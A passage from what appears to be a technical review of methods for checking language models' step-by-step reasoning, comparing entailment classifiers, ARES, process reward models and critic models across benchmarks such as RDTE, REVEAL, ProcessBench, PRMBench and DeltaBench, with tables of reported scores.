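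Weir and colleagues argue that the annotators had too little guidance about how strict to be. Their dataset, RDTE, has about 1,000 steps that ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote, each with two or three premises. RDTE's annotators first rated on a five-point scale how relevant and how redundant each premise was and, for science questions, whether it was true. They then rated whether the premises were sufficient for the conclusion, using more than 30 rules, such as a maximum of 4 if any premise scored 3 or lower. Alpha rose to 0.53. These annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had developed the rules together, so outsiders might agree less. Only 27% of the steps scored 4 or 5 for sufficiency, which Weir and colleagues count as valid.

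Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, found similar levels of agreement. Their benchmark, REVEAL, contains three language models' answers to general knowledge questions. Five annotators labeled each step, separating factual claims that need a source from inferences that draw on earlier steps. Alpha was 0.49 for the factual claims and 0.46 for the inferences. The researchers set aside 18% of the answers because, for at least one step, no three annotators chose the same label. Annotators sometimes disagreed about an inference because an earlier inference in the chain was bad.

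Disagreement on this scale makes a classifier's accuracy harder to interpret, because some of its apparent mistakes will be steps on which careful people also disagree. REVEAL removes disputed cases, which gives cleaner labels but makes the test easier than real checking.

### How accurate the scorers are

Weir and colleagues tested several scorers on RDTE and measured them by F0.5, which combines *precision* (the share of accepted steps that are valid) and *recall* (the share of valid steps that the scorer accepts), with more weight on precision. A scorer that accepted every step would get about 32 on the full dataset.

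| Scorer | Science questions | Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa filter from an earlier tree system | 37 | 36 |
| Entailer | 48 | 38 |
| GPT-4 with the annotators' rules and examples | 59 | 53 |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-4's judgments | 66 | 56 |

The older scorers do little better than accepting every inference. Weir and colleagues trained the RoBERTa model in the last row on thousands of steps that GPT-4 had judged by the annotators' rules. The result suggests that a small model can learn to judge single inferences about as well as a much larger one.

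RoBERTa's lead over GPT-4 depends on the weight given to precision, though. RoBERTa has a precision of 68% and a recall of 57%, compared with 55% and 90% for GPT-4. If precision and recall were weighted equally, RoBERTa would score 62 and GPT-4 68.

A recall of 57% means a false-alarm rate of 43% per step. If false alarms were independent, RoBERTa would pass only 19% of correct three-step trees. A tree-building system can still work at this rate because it has other candidate steps to choose from. Weir and colleagues' system answered 79.2% of EntailmentBank questions correctly with the newly trained scorers and 72.8% with more generic ones. If the same classifier were used to check finished proofs, it would reject most correct proofs with several steps.

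A classifier's accuracy also depends on what it judges. In REVEAL, Jacovi and colleagues tested a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained to decide whether one text supports another. It beat much larger models at deciding whether a Wikipedia paragraph supported a factual claim, with a macro-F1 of 88.4 (the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts). It scored 47.3 at deciding whether a step followed from the earlier ones, barely better than calling every step correct, while PaLM-2-L, a large Google model, scored 77.6. The smaller model's ability to check single facts evidently didn't carry over to combining several statements.

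### Step-by-step checking in REVEAL

Jacovi and colleagues also compared step-by-step checking with a single verdict on the complete answer. In the step-by-step version, a model judged each step's relevance, type, factual support and logic, and a program rejected the answer if any step failed. Step-by-step checking raised macro-F1 for all four models tested, from 61.9 to 76.4 for PaLM-2-L and from 35.6 to 71.9 for GPT-3.

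These are large gains, but about 80% of the answers were flawed, which favors a method with many chances to reject. Most of the improvement was on flawed answers, and neither method was good at recognizing correct ones. Rejecting every answer would have scored 44, higher than three of the four models scored when giving a single verdict. The answers averaged only 3.4 steps, so false alarms had few chances to accumulate. The step-by-step version also used several queries per step.

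Both methods were also given evidence and answers already split into sentences, so comparing them doesn't show whether writing the reasoning as steps helps. Yang, Tafjord, Weir and their colleagues didn't test this either, because they never ran their classifiers on the same arguments written as free-form traces.

### Dropping unsound statements before the next check

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) works out how many labeled examples a verifier needs to learn to find the first faulty step. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, which scores each step using only the earlier statements that seem sound. ARES can use a general language model instead of a specially trained classifier to estimate how likely a set of premises is to entail a conclusion.

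ARES goes through the argument many times. On each pass, it scores the first step against the given facts, then keeps that step's conclusion with probability equal to the score and otherwise drops it. It does the same for each later step, scoring it against whatever has been kept so far. A step's final score is its average score over all passes.

With the invented scores for Ruth, ARES keeps step 1 on 95% of passes, step 2 on 30%, and both on about 28.5%. Suppose step 3 scores 0.98 when both are present and 0.05 otherwise. Its final score is then 0.285 × 0.98 + 0.715 × 0.05, or about 0.32. A checker that treated all the earlier statements as true would score step 3 at 0.98. ARES thus marks accumulation errors as well as native ones, and it doesn't need links from each step to its premises.

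You et al. prove how many passes are enough to bring the scores close to the values that infinitely many passes would produce. For a ten-step argument, 265 passes give a 90% chance that every score is within 0.1 of its value. In their tests, 17 passes worked almost as well. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so more passes don't correct a score that is wrong because the language model misjudged the inferences.

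The table shows macro-F1 for ARES and two alternatives. One checks each step separately but reads all the earlier statements, and the other reads the whole chain and judges every step in a single response.

| Checker and dataset | ARES | Each step, all earlier text | Whole chain at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o-mini** | | | |
| Mathematics solutions (PRMBench) | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Long model traces (DeltaBench) | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
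| Artificial rule chains | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Recipes | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| **Qwen3-4B** | | | |
| Mathematics solutions (PRMBench) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Long model traces (DeltaBench) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Artificial rule chains | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Recipes | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.37 |

With GPT-4o-mini, nearly all of the improvement on long traces comes from separate checks, and dropping unsound statements adds almost nothing. On the mathematics solutions, ARES does only as well as judging the whole chain.

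ARES does best on the artificial chains, where it keeps a macro-F1 of at least 0.89 up to 50 steps while the other methods fall to between 0.30 and 0.40. You et al. built these chains to contain many accumulation errors and counted each one as an error to find. In one of their examples, all three methods in the table mark the first bad step, but only ARES also marks the step that depends on it. The three would tie on that example if they were scored only on locating the first error.

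Qwen3-4B, with about 4 billion parameters, is closer to a weak verifier, and ARES helps it less. Among the methods that You and colleagues tested with this model, ARES came first only on the artificial chains. On recipes, a simpler method that compares statements in pairs reached 0.60. You and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B often accepted whatever claim came next, and when a checker doesn't detect that a statement is unsound, ARES has no basis for dropping it.

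## Benchmark results on step-divided solutions and on long free-form traces

The classifiers for entailment trees need stated premises, which most model-written solutions lack. Process reward models (PRMs) and critic models don't need them. Researchers have tested both kinds of checker on short solutions divided into steps and on long free-form traces, and the scores on long traces are much lower. The tests differ in too many other ways to show that dividing reasoning into steps makes errors easier to find.

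### How a process reward model learns to score steps

A PRM usually starts as an ordinary language model. Zheng and colleagues made one from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. They replaced its final layer, which predicted the next word, with one that estimates whether the step that has just ended is correct. One pass through a solution therefore produces a score for every step.

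Training adjusts the model to reduce a classification loss. In the standard form, *p* is the model's score for a step, *y* is 1 if the step is labeled correct and 0 if it is labeled wrong, and each step contributes

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A wrong step that the model scores at 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss, and one that it scores at 0.1 adds only 0.1.

The labels can come from people, as in PRM800K, the dataset behind *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023). Its annotators labeled each step in a model's solutions to competition problems as 1, 0 or −1. Zheng and colleagues trained their PRM on this dataset and treated both 1 and 0 as correct.

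Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so Wang and colleagues, who built a PRM called Math-Shepherd, estimated the labels. Their method has a model finish the solution many times from the end of a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer:

estimated label = completions that reach the correct answer / completions sampled

If six of eight completions from the end of step 2 reach the correct final answer, step 2 gets an estimate of 0.75. The method requires only the correct final answer, and no person has to read the step.

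Zheng and colleagues point out two faults in these estimates. First, the estimates depend on the model that writes the completions. A weak model may rarely solve a hard problem even from a sound start, which makes correct steps look bad, while a strong model may recover from a mistake, which makes the mistake look harmless. Second, a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. If Ruth really did enter the archive, a model that continued from the invalid inference about her signature would nearly always reach the correct conclusion, so the inference would get a high estimate. Zheng and colleagues' count for Omni-MATH showed that flawed solutions with correct answers are common on hard problems.

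The PRM's first-error prediction is the earliest step that scores below a chosen threshold, or "no error" if none does. If five steps score 0.97, 0.91, 0.62, 0.88 and 0.35, a threshold of 0.5 puts the first error at step 5, a threshold of 0.7 puts it at step 3, and a threshold of 0.3 gives "no error".

A critic model needs no threshold or special training. Zheng and colleagues gave general language models a problem and a solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked them to examine each paragraph and return the number of the earliest one with an error. The critic can work through a doubtful calculation before deciding, whereas a PRM has to give its score immediately. The critic also reads the whole solution in one query, so this is whole-solution checking, although the text is already divided into steps.

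### ProcessBench: locating the first error

ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, has 3,400 solutions to problems from four collections: GSM8K (school problems), MATH (competition problems), and the harder OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions, which average between five and nine steps. Half of the sampled solutions had correct final answers.

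Three experts marked each solution, and the researchers added up to two more if needed to get three who agreed. They left out solutions that never reached this agreement, which, as in REVEAL, probably makes the test easier than checking in practice. Among the solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones.

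The table gives localization F1, multiplied by 100, for some of the checkers.

| Checker | Parameters | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PRMs** | | | | | | |
| Math-Shepherd, estimated labels | 7B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork | 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Trained on PRM800K, human labels | 7B | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
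| **Critic models** | | | | | | |
| Qwen2.5-Math | 7B | 26.8 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 12.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5 | 7B | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 14B | 69.3 | 53.3 | 45.0 | 41.3 | 52.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 65.6 | 53.1 | 40.0 | 38.3 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72B | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (reasoning model) | 32B | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning model) | Undisclosed | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

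Larger critics generally do better, although the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 beats the 32-billion one. Every checker in the table does worse on the two hardest collections than on GSM8K. The largest Qwen2.5 critic does worse mostly because it misses more errors. It locates 62.8% of the errors in GSM8K solutions and 36.6% of those in Omni-MATH solutions, while the share of correct solutions it passes falls only from 96.9% to 90.9%.

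Small critics can fail in opposite ways. On Omni-MATH, Llama-3.1-8B locates 32% of errors but passes less than 1% of correct solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B passes 98.3% of correct solutions but locates less than 1% of errors. Both have an F1 below 2, so neither is useful for deciding which solutions to trust.

Training on human labels greatly improves error detection. The PRM trained on PRM800K and the Qwen2.5-Math critic start from the same 7-billion-parameter model. On Omni-MATH, the PRM locates 29.8% of errors and the critic 6.9%, while they pass almost the same share of correct solutions (86.3% and 88.0%). The PRM also does much better than Math-Shepherd, but those two started from different models, so the labels may explain only part of the gap.

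This PRM's main weakness is failing to locate errors rather than raising false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it locates only 35.7% of the errors but passes 87.3% of correct solutions, which average 8.7 steps. If its false alarms were independent from step to step, that pass rate would imply a false-alarm rate of about 1.5% per step, which is low enough for solutions of this length.

The Skywork PRM has a much bigger problem with false alarms. It passes 82.9% of correct solutions on GSM8K but only 31.9% on OlympiadBench. Zheng and colleagues had chosen its threshold using GSM8K, so they also tried the best threshold for each collection. On OlympiadBench, this raised F1 only from 22.9 to 27.1. Most of the drop therefore comes from scores that don't separate good steps from bad ones on hard problems, rather than from the threshold.

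The comparison favors the open critics because they used more computation. Each answered eight times and the researchers took the majority verdict, while each PRM scored a solution once. When QwQ gives a single answer, picking the most likely word at each point, its average falls from 71.5 to about 49, below that of the PRM trained on PRM800K. The method of choosing words also changed, so the loss of voting may not explain the whole drop. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, voting lowers the average from about 37 to 32.6. In theory, voting has this effect on a critic that makes the same mistakes repeatedly.

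ProcessBench also gives limited evidence about weak verifiers, because its published scores don't show how well small checkers find the errors of much larger models. The scores combine all the solutions, about 41% of which came from models with at least 70 billion parameters and most of the rest from models with 8 billion or fewer. A 7-billion-parameter checker is therefore often judging a model of about its own size.

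### PRMBench: finding planted errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025) built *PRMBENCH* to test whether checkers can recognize particular kinds of error. They had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct solutions from PRM800K to include a chosen kind of flaw, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 cases with 83,456 labeled steps. The solutions average 13.4 steps, about two of which are wrong.

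Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged the alteration correct and reasonable in over 92% of them. That leaves a small but significant share in which a verifier might be marked wrong for a correct judgment. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

In PRMBench, a checker has to judge every step instead of only finding the first error. The checker's score is a weighted combination of two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for wrong steps. Random guessing scores 50.

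| Checker | Overall | Unsound steps | Redundant steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd PRM, 7B | 47.0 | 45.7 | 44.0 |
| Skywork PRM, 1.5B | 61.1 | 64.9 | 52.0 |
| Skywork PRM, 7B | 65.1 | 68.5 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 7B | 65.5 | 71.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math PRM, 72B | 68.2 | 73.9 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o as critic | 66.8 | 70.9 | 57.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as critic | 68.8 | 71.8 | 68.5 |
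| People | 83.8 | 84.3 | 80.2 |

Size matters less here than for the critics on ProcessBench. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math PRM scores less than three points higher than the 7-billion-parameter version. Both perform at chance on redundant steps, which add nothing to a solution but may be valid. Training a PRM to tell right steps from wrong ones does little to teach it to flag redundant ones, so the overall score understates how well these models find actual mistakes.

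Some PRMs approve almost everything. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B judges 95% of correct steps correctly but only 13% of wrong ones. For GPT-4o, the figures are 82.9% and 58.2%. GPT-4o thus rejects about 17% of the steps labeled correct, which is a high rate for a 13-step solution, but not all of these rejections are clear false alarms. The first wrong step comes at about step 8 on average, and most of the steps after it are labeled correct. If one of these later steps relies on the wrong one, a checker may reject it for carrying the error forward, and PRMBench may count that rejection as a mistake. ProcessBench avoids this problem because it ignores everything after the first error.

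A good PRMBench score doesn't predict success at picking the best of several solutions, another common use of PRMs. Song and colleagues had seven PRMs each choose among eight solutions to competition problems. Math-Shepherd, which scored lowest of the seven on PRMBench, chose a correct answer 74.3% of the time, compared with 73.4% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math PRM, which scored highest. All seven were within about two and a half points of each other on this task, so their order means little, but the result shows that a PRM can be useful for choosing answers without being able to locate the error in a faulty solution.

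### Written analysis, step labels and small critics

In an early experiment, Zheng, Lou and colleagues (2024, *Critic-CoT*) tried to separate the effect of a critic's written analysis from that of its step-by-step verdicts. They trained one version of Llama-3-70B to analyze each step in writing and then label it right or wrong, another to label the steps without analysis, and a third to give only a single verdict on the solution.

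| What the critic writes | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, MATH500 | Faulty solutions caught, GSM8K | Faulty solutions caught, MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis and step labels | 92.3% | 72.2% | 58.2% | 73.7% |
| Step labels only | 89.5% | 63.8% | 22.8% | 35.9% |
| One verdict | 88.0% | 63.0% | 28.9% | 39.0% |

Removing the analysis lowers accuracy, and removing the step labels as well lowers it a little more. These figures measure accuracy at judging whether a solution is correct, not at locating its first error. They're less informative than they look, because each version seems to have judged its own solutions, and the full version solved the most problems. On GSM8K, the three versions solved 91.7%, 88.0% and 87.7% of problems, so approving every solution would have been almost as accurate as the critics.

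The critic catches about twice as many faulty solutions with written analysis as with step labels alone. With step labels alone, it catches slightly fewer than with a single verdict. However, a larger share of its rejections are mistaken when it writes an analysis. On MATH500, 66.1% of the solutions it rejects with analysis are wrong, compared with 80.2% with step labels alone. Still, the experiment suggests that asking a model for a verdict on each step does little good unless it also works through the step.

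Later work got good results from small critics without step labels. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, trained two critics with 14 billion parameters, first on about 10,000 written critiques and then by reinforcement learning. A critic received one reward for correctly judging whether a solution's final answer was right. When it correctly rejected a solution, another model used the critique to revise the solution eight times, and the critic received a second reward equal to the share of revisions that reached the correct answer. The second reward encourages critiques that identify what is actually wrong with the solution.

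| Critic | Average F1 on ProcessBench |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, prompted | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B after RefCritic training | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, prompted | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, prompted | 68.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after RefCritic training | 77.1 |

The DeepSeek models in the table are small models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Even without critic training, the 7-billion-parameter version beats the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on this benchmark. Much of the improvement in small checkers therefore came from using models that reason at length before answering. RefCritic training also lengthened the critics' outputs, from about 500 to 3,500 tokens for the Qwen2.5 version and from 3,000 to 8,000 for the DeepSeek version. The check can be longer than the solution when the solution is short.

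Tang and colleagues used a separate model to extract the step each critique marked as wrong, so the critics didn't have to answer in a strict format. They also found that a correct verdict may not reflect any understanding of the error. After the first stage of training, the Qwen2.5 critic's accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the share of correct revisions based on its critiques rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The model it was checking solved 14.4% of the problems unaided, so a critic that rejected every solution would probably have scored above 80.6%.

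In one experiment, Tang and colleagues used the DeepSeek-based critic to filter answers from a clearly larger reasoning model, the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, before taking a majority vote. With 32 answers per problem, the filter raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points over voting alone, more than QwQ's own critiques did. The gain is small and is in final-answer accuracy rather than in locating errors, but it is some evidence that a smaller critic can help a stronger model.

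### DeltaBench: errors in long traces

The best-known step benchmarks use solutions of about a dozen steps. Reasoning models write traces that can run to hundreds of short paragraphs, and marking each one by hand would be very tedious. For DeltaBench, He and colleagues therefore split each trace at its blank lines and had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one subtask. They divided any section of more than 50 pieces again. The traces average 16 sections.

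The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. About 45% of the traces cover mathematics, 30% programming and the rest science or general reasoning. He and colleagues first used automatic tests to find traces that were probably wrong, then sent those to annotators with graduate degrees. For each section, the annotators recorded whether it contained an error, whether it was useful, whether it tried a new approach and whether it reflected on earlier work. Three people annotated each trace and two others reviewed it, at an average cost of about $15.

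Critics had to list every faulty section. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with an average F1 of 40.8. On average, it found 57% of the faulty sections in a trace, but only 37% of the sections it flagged were faulty. GPT-4o scored 30.9, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 18.6, and o1-mini, which had done best on ProcessBench, scored 19.9.

He et al. traced some of the low scores to critics that didn't do the task. DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview sometimes didn't follow the instructions, and smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs often solved the problem themselves instead of checking the trace. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B reached 68.8 on ProcessBench but only 12.6 on their benchmark, and the lower score is very weak evidence about whether it could have found the errors.

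Process reward models (PRMs) scored lower than the best critics, but their results depend heavily on the score threshold for flagging an error. He et al. set it at one standard deviation below the mean score across the dataset. They also tried a cutoff based on the lowest 5% of scores.

| PRM | F1, mean minus one standard deviation | F1, lowest 5% | Lowest-scored section is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
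| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 29.2 | 46.5 | 49.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B | 26.4 | 40.4 | 41.1% |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek, 8B | 12.0 | 30.9 | 12.6% |
| Skywork, 7B | 2.2 | 23.5 | 31.6% |

With the first threshold, the Skywork PRM flags almost nothing, so its F1 is close to zero. Yet the section it scores lowest is faulty in nearly a third of the traces, so its scores contain some information about where the errors are. With the second threshold, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math PRM beats GPT-4 Turbo. He et al. think this threshold overstates how well the PRMs perform because it flags a fixed share of sections, which suits a dataset of mostly faulty traces. It would raise many false alarms on a set of correct traces. A claim that critics beat PRMs on long traces therefore depends on which threshold is used.

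Critics do worse on longer traces, with markedly lower F1 at 4,000 to 7,000 tokens than at 1,000 to 3,000. PRM scores are steadier, which He and colleagues attribute to PRMs judging sections in order instead of the whole trace at once. This is the most direct evidence in DeltaBench for step-by-step checking, but it is weak. Harder problems tend to get longer traces, so difficulty may explain part of the critics' decline. And PRMs that already score poorly on short traces can't drop much on longer ones.

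The critics were also worse at judging their own traces than other models' traces. DeepSeek-R1 had the largest gap, with an F1 36% lower on its own traces. This fits the worry that a checker will accept faulty inferences it would make itself, though some models' traces may also have been harder to check than others.

### When a trace retracts its own mistakes

Long traces raise a labeling problem that short solutions mostly avoid. Suppose that a model reasons about Ruth as follows:

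1. Ruth signed the register, so she entered the archive on Monday.
2. Wait, people who don't enter can sign the register too, so that doesn't follow.
3. But a photograph shows her at the reading table on Monday.
4. So Ruth had a chance to see the letter on Monday.

Two competent annotators could agree on all the facts about this argument and still give different answers about where the first error is. Step 1 contains an invalid inference, so a checker asked for the earliest bad step should name it. But step 2 withdraws that inference and step 4 doesn't depend on it, so a checker asked whether the argument supports its conclusion should find no error.

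Other cases are harder, such as when a model tries out an assumption without asserting it, abandons a sound approach, or retracts a mistaken result but later uses it again. In the last case, the faulty reasoning is in the earlier step but the damage comes from the later use, so an annotator could reasonably label either step as the first error.

DeltaBench avoids part of the problem because it requires checkers to find every faulty section, not just the first. Its annotators mark a section as wrong if it contains any error. Taken literally, this rule counts a mistake even if a later section corrects it. A separate reflection label records that the model reconsidered, but the F1 score gives a checker no credit for noticing that a mistake no longer matters.

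Estimated labels have the opposite bias. If a model often corrects its own mistakes, completions that start from a faulty step will often still reach the right answer, so the step gets a high estimate. That estimate may fairly measure the model's chance of success, but it doesn't measure whether the step is valid. A PRM for self-correcting traces has to be trained either to predict success or to detect invalid steps, and a checker that predicts success well may be poor at finding errors.

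Premise links would help here. In the example, step 4 would cite step 3 and not step 1, showing that the bad inference no longer affects the conclusion. An annotator could then label the first unsupported step among those the conclusion depends on. Someone would still have to identify the links correctly, which is difficult in a long trace with many false starts.

### Why the gap between benchmarks doesn't measure structure

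GPT-4o averages 61.9 on ProcessBench and 30.9 on DeltaBench. Even if the first benchmark represents structured reasoning and the second free-form reasoning, they also differ in almost every other respect, so the twofold gap may not be due to structure.

| | ProcessBench | PRMBench | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Mathematics | Mathematics | Mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning |
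| Source of the reasoning | 12 Qwen and Llama models | Correct solutions from PRM800K, mostly altered by GPT-4o | Three reasoning models |
| Average length | 5 to 9 steps | 13 steps | 16 sections |
| Errors | Natural | Planted | Natural |
| Labels | First faulty step | Every step | Every section |
| Mix of cases | Half have correct final answers | Nearly all contain a planted flaw | Selected as probably faulty |
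| Score | Localization F1 | Weighted F1 over steps | F1 over faulty sections, averaged over traces |

Difficulty alone can produce a large gap. ProcessBench solutions all have the same kind of step boundaries, yet the largest Qwen2.5 critic drops 24 points, from 76.2 on GSM8K to 52.2 on Omni-MATH. That is not far short of GPT-4o's 31-point gap between the step-divided and free-form benchmarks.

The choice of score matters at least as much. He et al. also report how often some critics identified the first faulty section, which is closer to what ProcessBench measures on faulty solutions. The next table compares that rate with how often critics located the first error on Omni-MATH, the hardest part of ProcessBench for most critics.

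| Critic | Average F1, ProcessBench | F1, DeltaBench | First errors located, Omni-MATH | First errors located, DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.9 | 30.9 | 45.2% | 36.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 49.3 | 26.7 | 24.1% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.6 | 18.6 | 26.2% | 22.3% |

All three critics have far lower F1 scores on long traces than on short solutions. But GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen2.5 are only somewhat worse at locating the first error in long traces, and the larger Qwen2.5 is better. Much of the apparent gap therefore comes from how the benchmarks are scored. Long traces may still be harder to check, because the comparison leaves out false alarms on correct reasoning, and locating an error within a section is easier than locating the exact step.

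ProcessBench and DeltaBench also don't compare structured with unstructured reasoning. Both test checkers on text with added boundaries but no premise links, and neither includes the same reasoning in another form.

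## Controlled comparisons of whole-solution and step-by-step checking

A controlled comparison has a checker judge the same solution in two ways, changing only what the checker reads or has to answer. The problem's difficulty, the solution's length and its errors stay the same, so they can't explain a difference in the results. Five experiments come close to this design. In most of them, checkers locate more errors when they judge one step at a time. But the increase in false alarms varies widely, and it's often unclear which part of the change caused the improvement.

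### The same traces, judged whole and step by step

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, 2023) collected 2,186 traces from Google's large language model PaLM 2. The traces cover five kinds of puzzle: sorting words alphabetically, tracking objects as people swap them, working out an order from clues, arithmetic, and closing sequences of brackets. A program located the first mistake in most of the bracket traces, and people without special training did so for the other puzzles. The annotators almost always agreed (Krippendorff's alpha was about 0.98 or higher), so disputed labels are much less of a problem here than in the datasets of entailment steps.

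The researchers then had several models check the traces in three ways:

- Whole trace: the checker reads everything and names the first wrong step, or answers that there is none.
- Each step, yes or no: the checker reads the trace up to one step and gives a one-word verdict on that step. The first "no" counts as its answer.
- Each step, with reasoning: the checker reads the same text but works through the step in writing before its verdict.

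GPT-4's accuracy was 39.8% when it judged whole traces, 52.9% when it gave a one-word verdict on each step, and 43.4% when it wrote out its reasoning. About 89% of the traces contain a mistake, so accuracy is a poor measure of false alarms. Tyen and colleagues also report separate results for traces with and without mistakes, and localization F1 can be calculated from these.

| Task | Average steps | Whole trace | Each step, yes or no | Each step, with reasoning |
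|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Only six of the logical deduction traces are free of mistakes, so the F1 for that task is unreliable. On the brackets task, the step-by-step tests also used fewer traces than the whole-trace test.

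Giving a one-word verdict on each step, rather than checking the whole trace at once, helps GPT-4 on the three tasks with longer traces and makes little difference on the two with about five steps. If whole-trace checks worked equally well at every length, step-by-step checking should help less on longer traces, because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. But on the bracket task, when GPT-4 read traces whole, it passed 98% of the correct ones and located only 7% of the mistakes, which is consistent with skimming.

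False alarms did accumulate across steps. GPT-4 passed 79% of correct bracket traces when it gave a one-word verdict on each step, but only 14% when it wrote out its reasoning. If the alarms were independent, these pass rates would imply false-alarm rates of about 1% and 8% per step. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra response gives the model another chance to report a mistake, which could explain why it passed fewer correct traces when checking single steps than when checking whole traces. But written reasoning caused a larger drop without adding queries, so that drop needs another explanation. Written reasoning helped on shuffled objects, where it raised the share of mistakes located from 63% to 92% while GPT-4 passed nearly as many correct traces.

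GPT-3.5-Turbo is closer to a weak verifier, and neither approach made it useful. Given whole traces, it located at most 1.3% of the mistakes on any task. With one-word verdicts, it located between 2% and 25%, but accepted none of the correct traces for shuffled objects and only 5% of those for brackets.

Tyen and colleagues trained PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than the one that wrote the traces, to judge single steps. For each of the five tasks, they trained it only on the other four. Otter was more accurate than the larger model on four tasks. This comparison favors Otter because it sets Otter's step-by-step judgments against the larger model's whole-trace answers, but Otter also beat the larger model's one-word step verdicts on the same four tasks.

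*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models have trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when they are given a reference solution. It provides the reference to test whether models struggle to find mistakes because they don't know the right solution.

### Premises that the reasoner cites

Tyen and colleagues' checkers read everything up to the step they were judging. Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, also tried removing the earlier text that was irrelevant to the step. They had ChatGPT write solutions in a format called Natural Program. It first numbers the facts in the question, then writes each step with the numbers of the statements that step uses, such as "#6 (by #1 #5)". To check a step, ChatGPT reads only that step and the statements it cites.

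The researchers took 50 sound and 50 flawed examples from each of six datasets, mostly of mathematics problems. The average in the table is the mean of the two rates.

| What ChatGPT reads | Sound reasoning passed | Flawed reasoning caught | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution in ordinary prose | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step, with all earlier statements | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step, with cited premises only | 85% | 54% | 69% |
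| One step, with cited premises only, no worked example in the prompt | 75% | 31% | 53% |

ChatGPT wrote different solutions for the two tests, so the difference between 52% and 69% is weaker evidence for structured reasoning than it appears. The two middle rows are a much better comparison because they differ only in the amount of context. Both use the same format, one worked example and a separate check for each step. Cutting the context to the cited premises raises the average by 12 points. Including a worked example of a check raises it by 16, so the wording of the prompt matters at least as much.

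Removing irrelevant text mainly reduced false alarms. On questions about dates, ChatGPT accepted 26% of sound reasoning when it read all the earlier statements and 90% when it read only the cited ones, but it caught fewer flaws with the shorter context. The shorter context made almost no difference on a dataset that asks the model to join the last letters of several words. Ling and colleagues point out that each step of such a solution depends on all the previous ones, which leaves little irrelevant text to remove.

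A step can also be rejected for incomplete citations even when its calculation is correct. One problem states that 0.81 inches of rain fell in March and 0.35 inches less in April. ChatGPT correctly calculated 0.46 inches for April but cited only the second fact, and the check rejected the step. Ling and colleagues count this as catching a real flaw because the cited premise doesn't support the conclusion, but it would be a false alarm for someone who only wanted to know whether the calculation was right.

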